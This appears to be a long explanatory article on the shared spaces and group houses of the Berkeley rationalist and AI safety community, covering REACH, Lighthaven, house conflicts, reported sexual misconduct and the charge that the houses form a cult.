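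Spikes used events at REACH to get to know people and decide whether she trusted them enough to invite them to more private ones, an introduction she had been unable to give newcomers before. This worked only if established members came too. The critic worried that newcomers might settle for a place that was easy to enter and never reach the people they had come to meet. Someone who had moved to Berkeley a week earlier had heard that the older meetups mostly introduced new people to one another, but had already met a few established members at REACH. Another visitor arrived feeling very lonely, joined a conversation and took some of the group out to dinner. Spikes thought at least five people had become much more involved in the community because of REACH, and some were applying for jobs in areas that effective altruists consider important.

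REACH was least successful with children. Sound carried through the rooms, so noisy play and quiet discussion couldn't happen at the same time, and adults far outnumbered children among the regular users.

The centre also needed rules that a home doesn't. In a July survey, visitors said they didn't know when they could drop in or whether they had to be quiet, and found the social norms confusing. REACH responded with a code of conduct, scheduled quiet working days, and a list of "stewards" who could host events and let people in at other times. Donors, volunteers and event organisers could vote for a panel to settle disputes.

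The panel came too late to keep Hoffman as a donor. In June Spikes had asked a friend of his to stay away until there was a way to investigate complaints. In *Why I am no longer supporting REACH*, Hoffman objected that nobody had told him or his friend the details, and that months later he still had no answer. He thought residents could exclude people from their own home without explaining why, but that a community centre owed its members reasons. Spikes replied that the main accusation was public, that others had reported concerns in confidence, and that the new panel had needed to deal with a more urgent case first. She regretted the delay. Hoffman's distinction is a good one, but explaining the decision in full could have exposed people who had spoken to Spikes privately.

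The critic came back later in 2018 and thought REACH was improving. According to a comment by Czynski, it had closed by 2024. Nobody seems to have published when or why it closed, so it isn't clear whether the cause was money, the lease, or the pandemic.

### Lighthaven and the shared offices

In August 2021, Lightcone opened its first shared space, a Berkeley office for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality. By Lightcone's own figures, the office cost $70,000 a month in rent, about $35,000 in food and drink and about $5,000 for contractors. The total of about $110,000 a month was more than 18 times REACH's rent, and it excluded Lightcone's staff time.

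The office was also much harder to get into. In a 2022 guide for newcomers, ES and Vaidehi reported that about 140 people had access and about 40 worked there in a given week. That put the cost at about $2,750 a month for each regular user, more than the median rent for a one-bedroom flat in Berkeley in 2025. Lightcone estimated that guests increased the number of users by 30% to 50%, which would bring the cost down to about $2,000 a person. Applicants who weren't working on projects that excited Lightcone were unlikely to get in, and might never learn why. They could still visit if a member invited them, so they needed to know someone, much as they would for a house party.

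By the time Lightcone closed the office at the end of March 2023, it owned a building. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, someone from the organisation explained that it had bought an extremely run-down hotel to turn into a retreat venue, offices and community space. Lightcone had never owned property before. Ownership protected it from the kind of sudden rent increase that nearly closed REACH, but it had to pay for the renovation.

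The renovated hotel became Lighthaven. When Lightcone opened it for bookings in September 2023, it had seven buildings with 34 bedrooms, plus up to four rooms usable as bedrooms or meeting rooms. One house could hold sessions of up to 60 people, and the gardens had room for more than 200. No group house could match this, and REACH had only two guest rooms. According to the LessWrong wiki page *Lighthaven*, the campus has since hosted MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the forecasting festival Manifest and the bloggers' conference LessOnline. In 2025 it also hosted a writing residency called Inkhaven.

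But people couldn't use Lighthaven for small events as casually as they could a living room. Lightcone's guide price for parties in 2023 was $25 to $75 a person, or $1,250 to $3,750 for 50 guests. It offered large discounts, and sometimes free use, to groups whose work it thought was good for the world. REACH charged nothing for events that were free and open to the community, and suggested about $100 for a private one.

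People usually couldn't drop in at Lighthaven to work or talk. Raemon, commenting on the index by Philippon and colleagues, said the campus was closed to public co-working by default, with occasional exceptions. A weekly public meeting there to read Yudkowsky's essays was advertised on LessWrong. Apart from this meeting, the index left the campus out because its website didn't list events.

Some larger events were easier for outsiders to enter. In September 2026 Thornton described going with a friend to an evening for people afraid that AI would kill them. She made fun of nearly everything, from the espresso machine to the audience's soft hands. The organisers had invited 500 people, but she estimated the audience at about 70, falling to about 30 later. Her account is hostile and may be unfair to the speakers. Still, she got in and took part in a discussion with no wish to join the community,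 which would have been much less likely at a party in somebody's home.

Many of the workday meals and chance conversations that once happened mainly in group-house kitchens now happen in offices. Berkeley has two shared offices for AI safety, Constellation and FAR.Labs. In 2022 Constellation had no application form and mostly served staff of selected organisations. By 2025 it had a programme for visiting fellows, and short-term visitors could apply by email. FAR.Labs hosts visitors free for up to four weeks, serves lunch and dinner daily and has an event space for 50 people, according to its parent organisation's *Programs* page. A researcher new to Berkeley can therefore meet others in the field over dinner without knowing anyone who lives in a group house.

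This helps only people with relevant work to do. A rationalist programmer who wants friends, or a parent who wants other families nearby, has no obvious reason to apply to an AI safety office. According to the opening of the index, the Bay Area community still had an "entry problem". Many listed groups were dead, and conversation had moved to private online channels. The owner of an older public directory had forgotten to renew its web address, which lapsed until Screwtape bought it and put up a copy of the new index. Most AI safety events weren't advertised, so visitors had to hear about them from someone they knew.

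Several of the open gatherings in the index were held outside private homes. Newcomers could join Thursday dinners at restaurants near the university or an occasional Sunday brunch at a Thai temple in south Berkeley. The choir, which met near north Oakland, was open to anyone who could match a pitch, except during some rehearsal periods. These gatherings cost the organisers little and let people meet before anyone had to invite them home.

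### What people still needed houses for

Lighthaven's bedrooms are for visitors to events and programmes, and the shared offices don't advertise any lodging. People who wanted to live in Berkeley for a year still needed a lease, and usually housemates to share it. In 2022 ES and Vaidehi estimated that a private room near the downtown offices cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month, and a spot in a shared bedroom $900 to $1,200. Rents were high enough that some young people shared a bedroom to live near the new workplaces.

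Houses also remained useful for smaller gatherings. The Lodge and the Burrow, two effective altruist group houses in Berkeley, held monthly dinners open to newcomers in 2022, and other houses had parties and informal dinners. A fixed monthly dinner is a good compromise because residents open their home to strangers for only one evening a month.

People also kept looking for rooms in group houses after the new venues opened, since a free desk at FAR.Labs did not give them somewhere to live. In 2026, for example, a New Yorker asked online for a room in a communal house. The index referred people to the community's housing board, but added that asking people in the area would probably work best, because many rooms were filled by word of mouth.

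## Conflict, dependence and harm

Word of mouth fills rooms quickly, but a friend who recommends a house may not know how badly its residents get on. In 2021, when many people were considering moving back to the Bay Area, a former resident of Decision Tree in north Oakland warned of this problem in *Group house norms really do seem toxic to many people*. The warning drew dozens of replies, some from people who had also lived there and remembered the house quite differently.

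### Decision Tree

The writer had lived in the eight-bedroom house for about a year and described a great deal of conflict there. They said the worst of it came before they arrived, and took some of the blame for the rest. They cared a lot about cleanliness, couldn't bear much noise and were outspoken about some very unusual political beliefs. They also regretted having been combative.

Before moving west, the same person had spent about two years in a four-person flat in New York that usually hosted the local rationalist meetup. They had a good reputation there, and one acquaintance called them a peacemaker unprompted. This suggests the house mattered as well as the person. Eight people living together have many more chances to clash than four. But the writer had also changed cities, and the pandemic was straining households everywhere, so size can't explain the whole difference.

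The writer thought everything was worse when money was tight, as it was at Decision Tree. People in a large house often leave at short notice, and the others can't be choosy about a replacement when they need the rent. A badly matched newcomer leads to more quarrels, and presumably more departures.

Many people replied that Decision Tree was not typical of other houses. One commenter got the organisers' permission to explain why. An older group house in the Bay Area used to take in people who had lost a job, needed to escape abuse or wanted help moving to California. It gave them a couch, food and some emotional support for a few months. The hosts were good at offering only as much as they could comfortably give. The commenter knew of at least four guests who were much better off for their stay, and none who were worse off.

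But the house had only one couch, and many more people needed help. The hosts used a benefactor's money to create Decision Tree, a whole house for such people. They planned to subsidise the rent and have some residents act as advisers, as in a student hall.

A guest on a group house's couch had lived among people who were coping, but at Decision Tree most residents were in difficulty at once, and those who recovered fastest also left soonest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the newcomers need three months to recover and half need a year. Each person in the slower half stays four times as long, so at any moment they fill about four-fifths of the rooms, or about six of the eight. The house could help half its residents recover within three months and still feel like a place where hardly anyone gets better.

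The subsidy also prolonged some conflicts. Housemates who can't stand each other usually part when one of them finds another room, but some of Decision Tree's residents couldn't afford one, so they stayed and kept quarrelling.

Former residents disagreed about what the house was like. One called it awful, but had lived in quite a few other rationalist houses in the Bay Area and New York and enjoyed them all. Another stayed for a month, noticed no serious conflict and would happily have stayed longer. This guest learned only after moving in that the house had a special purpose, and never understood why the organisers had offered the room to someone who didn't particularly need help. The guest acknowledged that a month may be too short to see a feud. Knowing the departure date from the start also makes a stay easier.

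Several people who had never lived there said they had heard bad things about it. One of them warned that they might all have heard the same few stories.

A resident who had lived in another Bay Area house for nearly ten years, with both good and bad sets of housemates, found the warning slightly offensive. They compared it to announcing that polyamory (having several partners with everyone's consent) could be toxic for some people, which they considered true but not very informative. The writer answered that someone who had taken up polyamory because of the community and had a bad time would be right to say so.

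The replies show that Decision Tree was unusual, but they don't refute the warning, because the story of the house's origins supports the part about money. High rents in Berkeley can also leave residents short of cash and unable to move out, even in a house without a benefactor.

### How often houses fail

One commenter guessed, without any count to go on, that half of all rationalist group houses fall apart through conflict. A person who objected could think of only one public story of failure, Decision Tree. The shortage of public stories is weak evidence that failures are rare, because former residents who still want friends and work in the same circle have good reason to keep quiet. The Decision Tree writer expected to be judged harshly and published anyway, which few people would do.

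The two also seem to have counted different things. The objector didn't count a house as failed if one person moved out after a quarrel and the rest stayed, and hesitated to count disagreements over pandemic precautions as conflict. Since so many Berkeley houses closed in 2020, how those disagreements are classified could alone change the answer a great deal.

Even if the 50% figure were accurate, it would be less alarming than it sounds, because almost every rented house closes eventually. Suppose that each year one house in ten closes after a quarrel and another one in ten closes because people marry, change jobs or lose the lease. Half of all houses would then end in conflict, but the average house would last about five years, and the chance of it closing after a quarrel in any given year would be one in ten. The yearly figure is more relevant to someone choosing a room for twelve months,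 but nobody has tried to estimate it.

A third participant in the discussion thought that most group houses of any kind broke up because of conflict. This person was deeply involved in the rationalist community but had heard roughly as many such stories from outside it. If that impression is right, the risk comes mainly from sharing a home with several people.

### Why leaving can be hard

How much a bad house hurts someone depends largely on where else they could go. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of troubled groups inside and outside the rationalist community, told Brennan that people could come out of the same organisation with very different experiences. One of the main differences was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. "There isn't a substitute for a good BATNA," she said, using the negotiation theory term for the "best alternative to a negotiated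 agreement", or what a person has if no deal is reached.

A resident with savings, a job elsewhere and friends across town can complain about a housemate and accept the risk of having to find another room. Someone who found their job through one housemate, is dating another and sees most of their friends at the house's dinners has more to lose. After a single quarrel, they may lose the job, the relationship and the friends within a month, just when they need a couch to sleep on or a reference. If they couldn't find another shared home, they would also have to pay much more to live alone.

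A resident who depends on the others will put up with more to avoid falling out with them, and housemates who sense this have less reason to compromise. The house may then seem peaceful to visitors, so a lack of complaints isn't good evidence that everyone is content.

Tenancy law can make matters worse. Housemates can't legally vote someone out, so the person who complained may have to leave instead. And if the person behaving badly is the last original occupant of a rent-limited home, everyone else has a financial reason to want them to stay, because their departure lets the landlord charge market rent. Four people in a Berkeley home with a lease from the early 2010s might each pay about $500 more a month if they drove out the last original occupant. No public record shows this happening in a rationalist house, but residents would be wise to recognize the incentive before they have to judge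 a complaint.

Brennan interviewed ten people associated with groups on the edges of the rationalist community, several of which had gone badly wrong, and also spoke to people who knew the community's early years. Most members of the troubled groups were in a precarious position when they joined. Many were mentally ill, traumatised or out of work, or could barely pay for somewhere to sleep. Transgender people were especially likely to join, often because their families had cut them off and the group felt safe. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's friend. These ties probably made people franker, but a sample chosen this way can't show how common such groups are.

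Isolation also makes it harder to tell that anything is wrong. When a follower objected to something he had done, the leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, would consult several others and send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. This method would work at least as well in a group house, on someone who ate every meal with the same people.

Before Dragon Army, the Berkeley house with a commander, opened, one critic warned that residents would give up so much time with other people that the friends they were counting on might no longer be there when they left. Another suggested a short compulsory holiday away from the house to give residents some perspective. Someone else thought it would feel more natural for everyone to visit their family for a week around Thanksgiving.

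Brennan advised people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have several friends who aren't rationalists, and to be cautious about joining a demanding group if they have nowhere else to go. Brennan also advised friends of someone in a troubled group to stay in touch and talk about ordinary things, because attacking the group only makes the person defend it. This is also good advice for friends of an unhappy housemate, since a friend who stays in touch may later be able to offer a place to stay.

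Dependence alone does not make a group harmful. The residents of Benton House in Santa Clara relied on one nonprofit for their food and beds, and most of them seem to have benefited from living there. An interviewee from a group that turned out well told Brennan about starting a novel, helping someone immigrate and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Someone close to one of the troubled groups remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether a person who ate the last chip had intended to let their comrades down. Brennan concluded that groups did well when they worked on something outside themselves and badly when they spent their days analysing one another.

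Most of the interviewees also insisted that strange beliefs had done more damage than isolation had. One man allegedly murdered a witness in the case against several Zizians, a small group that others have linked to six violent deaths. Before his arrest, he seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog, which no rule about housing would have prevented.

### Reports of sexual misconduct

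The fullest report of misconduct tied to a shared home concerns a Victorian house in San Francisco. TIME described it in February 2023, in an investigation of sexual harassment and abuse in effective altruism. About a third of the residents were effective altruists, living with AI researchers, rationalists and startup founders. The man and woman who ran the house had signed the lease, managed the rent and decided the practical details of people moving in and out.

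In late 2021 a former girlfriend of the man accused him of sexual misconduct and told the female co-leader. The co-leader said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. She told the other residents about the accusation and recommended that he step down. Both women said the residents then turned on the co-leader. They also said they had gone to the police, who confirmed that the two reports existed but wouldn't say what they had done about them.

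The man denied both allegations. He told TIME that his former girlfriend had never accused him of anything during their four years together, and had done so only months after a messy break-up. He also said that he and the co-leader had "cuddled a lot" and that she was using the accusations to keep control of the house.

The residents used a shared online document to discuss what to do. One asked how to live with someone who had an X% chance of having done something horrible. Another replied that 1% to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, which implied a chance of between 27% and 96% that "you are living with someone who has done something horrible". These figures fit the chance that at least one person in a group of about 31 is guilty, since 1 − 0.99³¹ is about 27% and 1 − 0.9³¹ is about 96%. But the residents had to decide about one man whom two women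 had accused, and the calculation leaves out the accusations.

They brought in a mediator known in the community for handling such cases. The female co-leader said the mediator had told them never to go to the police and had treated damage to the man's career as the worst possible outcome. The mediator told TIME that this misrepresented her. She said she often advised against involving the police because it could be unhelpful and traumatic for the victim, and that she believed all the women, though she admitted she had not handled everything perfectly. She had recommended that both leaders step down, because others had told her that the female co-leader was using the accusation to seize power, but only the man resigned.

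It is impossible to tell from these accounts what happened between the man and his accusers, but the weaknesses of the process are clearer. The residents had no training, they shared a home with the accused man and one of his accusers, and their decision would affect who ran the house. An employer can at least send two people home while somebody else investigates, but these two lived together.

TIME also reported that an influential effective altruist arranged for a woman to fly to the UK for a job interview, and she discovered that he expected her to stay at his home. She said he told her that he needed to masturbate before seeing her. When the same person controls the lodging and the job, a candidate may feel that she will lose the job if she asks for a hotel.

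Bloomberg published its own investigation in March 2023, based on interviews with eight women from the overlapping worlds of rationalism, effective altruism and AI safety. Five said that men in the community had sexually assaulted them or committed sexual misconduct against them. Young women often joined the scene through parties at rationalist or effective altruist group houses, which AI employers and investors also knew. Women who complained said they had lost friends and work. Some of the women spoke to both publications, so the two articles aren't independent samples.

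Julia Wise, who handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable remarks to serious allegations. She agreed that harassment happened but questioned whether the movement caused it, since misconduct is a problem throughout society and some of the accused had only attended an event years earlier. Her team later objected that the article described its work inaccurately. In a forum discussion of the Bloomberg article, some readers complained that several of the cases were years old and that the community had already acted on them. Another pointed out that most victims never report to anyone, so journalists had probably found only a fraction of the cases. None of these figures separates incidents in shared homes from those at conferences or on dates.

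One of the magazine's sources, an AI researcher who writes as Lucretia, connected the problem to housing. She warned women to be extremely careful about Silicon Valley's hacker houses, where a few men often control the lease and also have money and influence. She advised asking other women about a house before moving in, and looking for one where power is spread among people of different backgrounds and professions. She also distrusted community mediators, who might be untrained or even paid by the accused. She thought a good lawyer was safer, but a lawsuit could cost as much as $250,000. For most people in a shared room, the realistic choices are therefore to keep quiet, rely on the community or move.

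Newer reports concern technology houses elsewhere in the Bay Area. Tech Times UK's *Woman Climbed Gate to Escape Notorious AI Hacker House* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of houses including AGI House in Hillsborough, south of San Francisco, where some residents had paid up to $10,000 a month for a room. A woman told police that a resident had repeatedly pressed her for sex and that she had climbed over a gate to get away. Police logged 37 incidents at the house from 2022 onwards. At least 17 were complaints about large parties and events, so the total is a poor measure of how many people came to harm.

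In bdnews24.com's *Silicon Valley women share list of sexual misconduct allegations* (2026), which summarises a New York Post report, former residents of two other technology houses describe very different responses to complaints. A former resident of The Muse alleged that a man had sex with her while she was heavily impaired by ketamine. She said an organiser played down her account and suggested mediation. The Muse did not respond to the newspaper. A former resident of Launch House said the founders removed a man after women raised concerns, and then changed the locks. No court has ruled on the allegations in the report.

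These houses are useful for comparison because women in them described the same difficulty in reporting someone who belonged to both their home and their professional network. That difficulty doesn't depend on anyone's views about rationality. However, the houses weren't rationalist homes in Berkeley or Oakland, so they can't show how often misconduct happens in such homes. The Launch House founders also had the authority to remove a man quickly, which residents of an ordinary shared rental usually lack.

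### The charge that the houses are part of a cult

Several essays in autumn 2026 treated the private lives of Berkeley's rationalists as a reason to distrust AI safety. The bluntest, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026), describes everyone outside a core group around Eliezer Yudkowsky as, in effect, a smokescreen for that group and its ideas.

Gyges documents Yudkowsky's influence well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in powerful AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. But Yudkowsky's ideas could have reached Altman without anyone living in a group house. On the question of a cult, Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee known online as roon, who wrote that people like Yudkowsky were deep in "their sex cult". The remark is evidence of roon's opinion, but it may not have been a considered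 judgment about how anyone lives, because in the same exchange roon also called Yudkowsky a good man and one of the century's most powerful philosophers.

*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes a ceremony in December 2025 at which nearly 500 people sat in a Berkeley music hall while the lights went out one by one and the organiser said he didn't think humanity would make it. Duncan describes these people as a social scene in which friendships, love affairs and funding overlap, "not a secret society coordinating over dinner". They now want the public to trust them about AI.

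That description fits the evidence from the houses. The 2017 disclosure that a funder lived with two employees of the organisation receiving his grant is a better example of it than any ceremony. Such living arrangements are a good reason to ask for disclosure and independent decisions, but they don't show that the people involved were wrong about AI, because who someone lives with doesn't affect the strength of their arguments.

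*Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026) describes the movement's social life as a church and lists communal living among its elements, along with apocalyptic prophecy and messianic conviction. Shared housing alone is a poor sign of a cult, since the Berkeley Student Cooperative also houses its 1,300 members communally. Better signs are residents handing over their income, obeying a leader and losing touch with outsiders. Most rationalist housemates keep their own money and choose one another, and even Dragon Army's commander had no power to make residents do push-ups. Leverage's house in Oakland came much closer to a cult, since Leverage employed the researchers and met nearly all their needs.

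Brennan concedes more to the critics than most defenders would. The community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and several interviewees thought Yudkowsky's early essays contained the raw material for a cult. Some readers arrive hoping that a trustworthy authority will change how they think and give them a part in saving the world. But Brennan reports that Yudkowsky shows little interest in running a cult, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages isolation. Brennan, who belongs to the community, thought it seemed remarkably functional as a whole.

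One defence is that none of this is new in the region. Reason's *AI orgy gossip gets packaged as #MeToo* (2026) makes this argument about a series of sex parties that some AI researchers attended, placing them in a long local history of experiments in living. The magazine also objected that a news report about the parties gave no evidence that AI companies pressed female employees to attend. The criticism is fair, but it concerns parties rather than homes. A long local history of shared living also doesn't make it safe, since some earlier experiments may have hurt people too.

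Other group houses of the same period are a closer comparison. Ruiz and You found that some houses in San Francisco keep minutes of compulsory meetings and publish manifestos on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Residents circulate long guides to resolving conflict and reaching consensus. Writing such documents is more or less a local habit among people who work with software, though an outsider might mistake one from a Berkeley house for the rulebook of a sect.

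Other subcultures have similar quarrels. One person who replied to the Decision Tree warning had lived in a hippie cooperative in their twenties, where older, more responsible progressives fought with younger anarchists who wanted to party. They also met their wife there. Another had lived in both rationalist and ordinary group houses and had heard stories like Decision Tree's from several subcultures. In their experience, houses of rationalists, animal rights activists and artists had much the same advantages and dangers, which houses of strangers who met through an online advertisement didn't share. They thought such communities did more good than harm and expected to live in group houses again, but advised people to be especially careful, because housemates in a close-knit scene have so much else in common that quarrels usually spread beyond the house.
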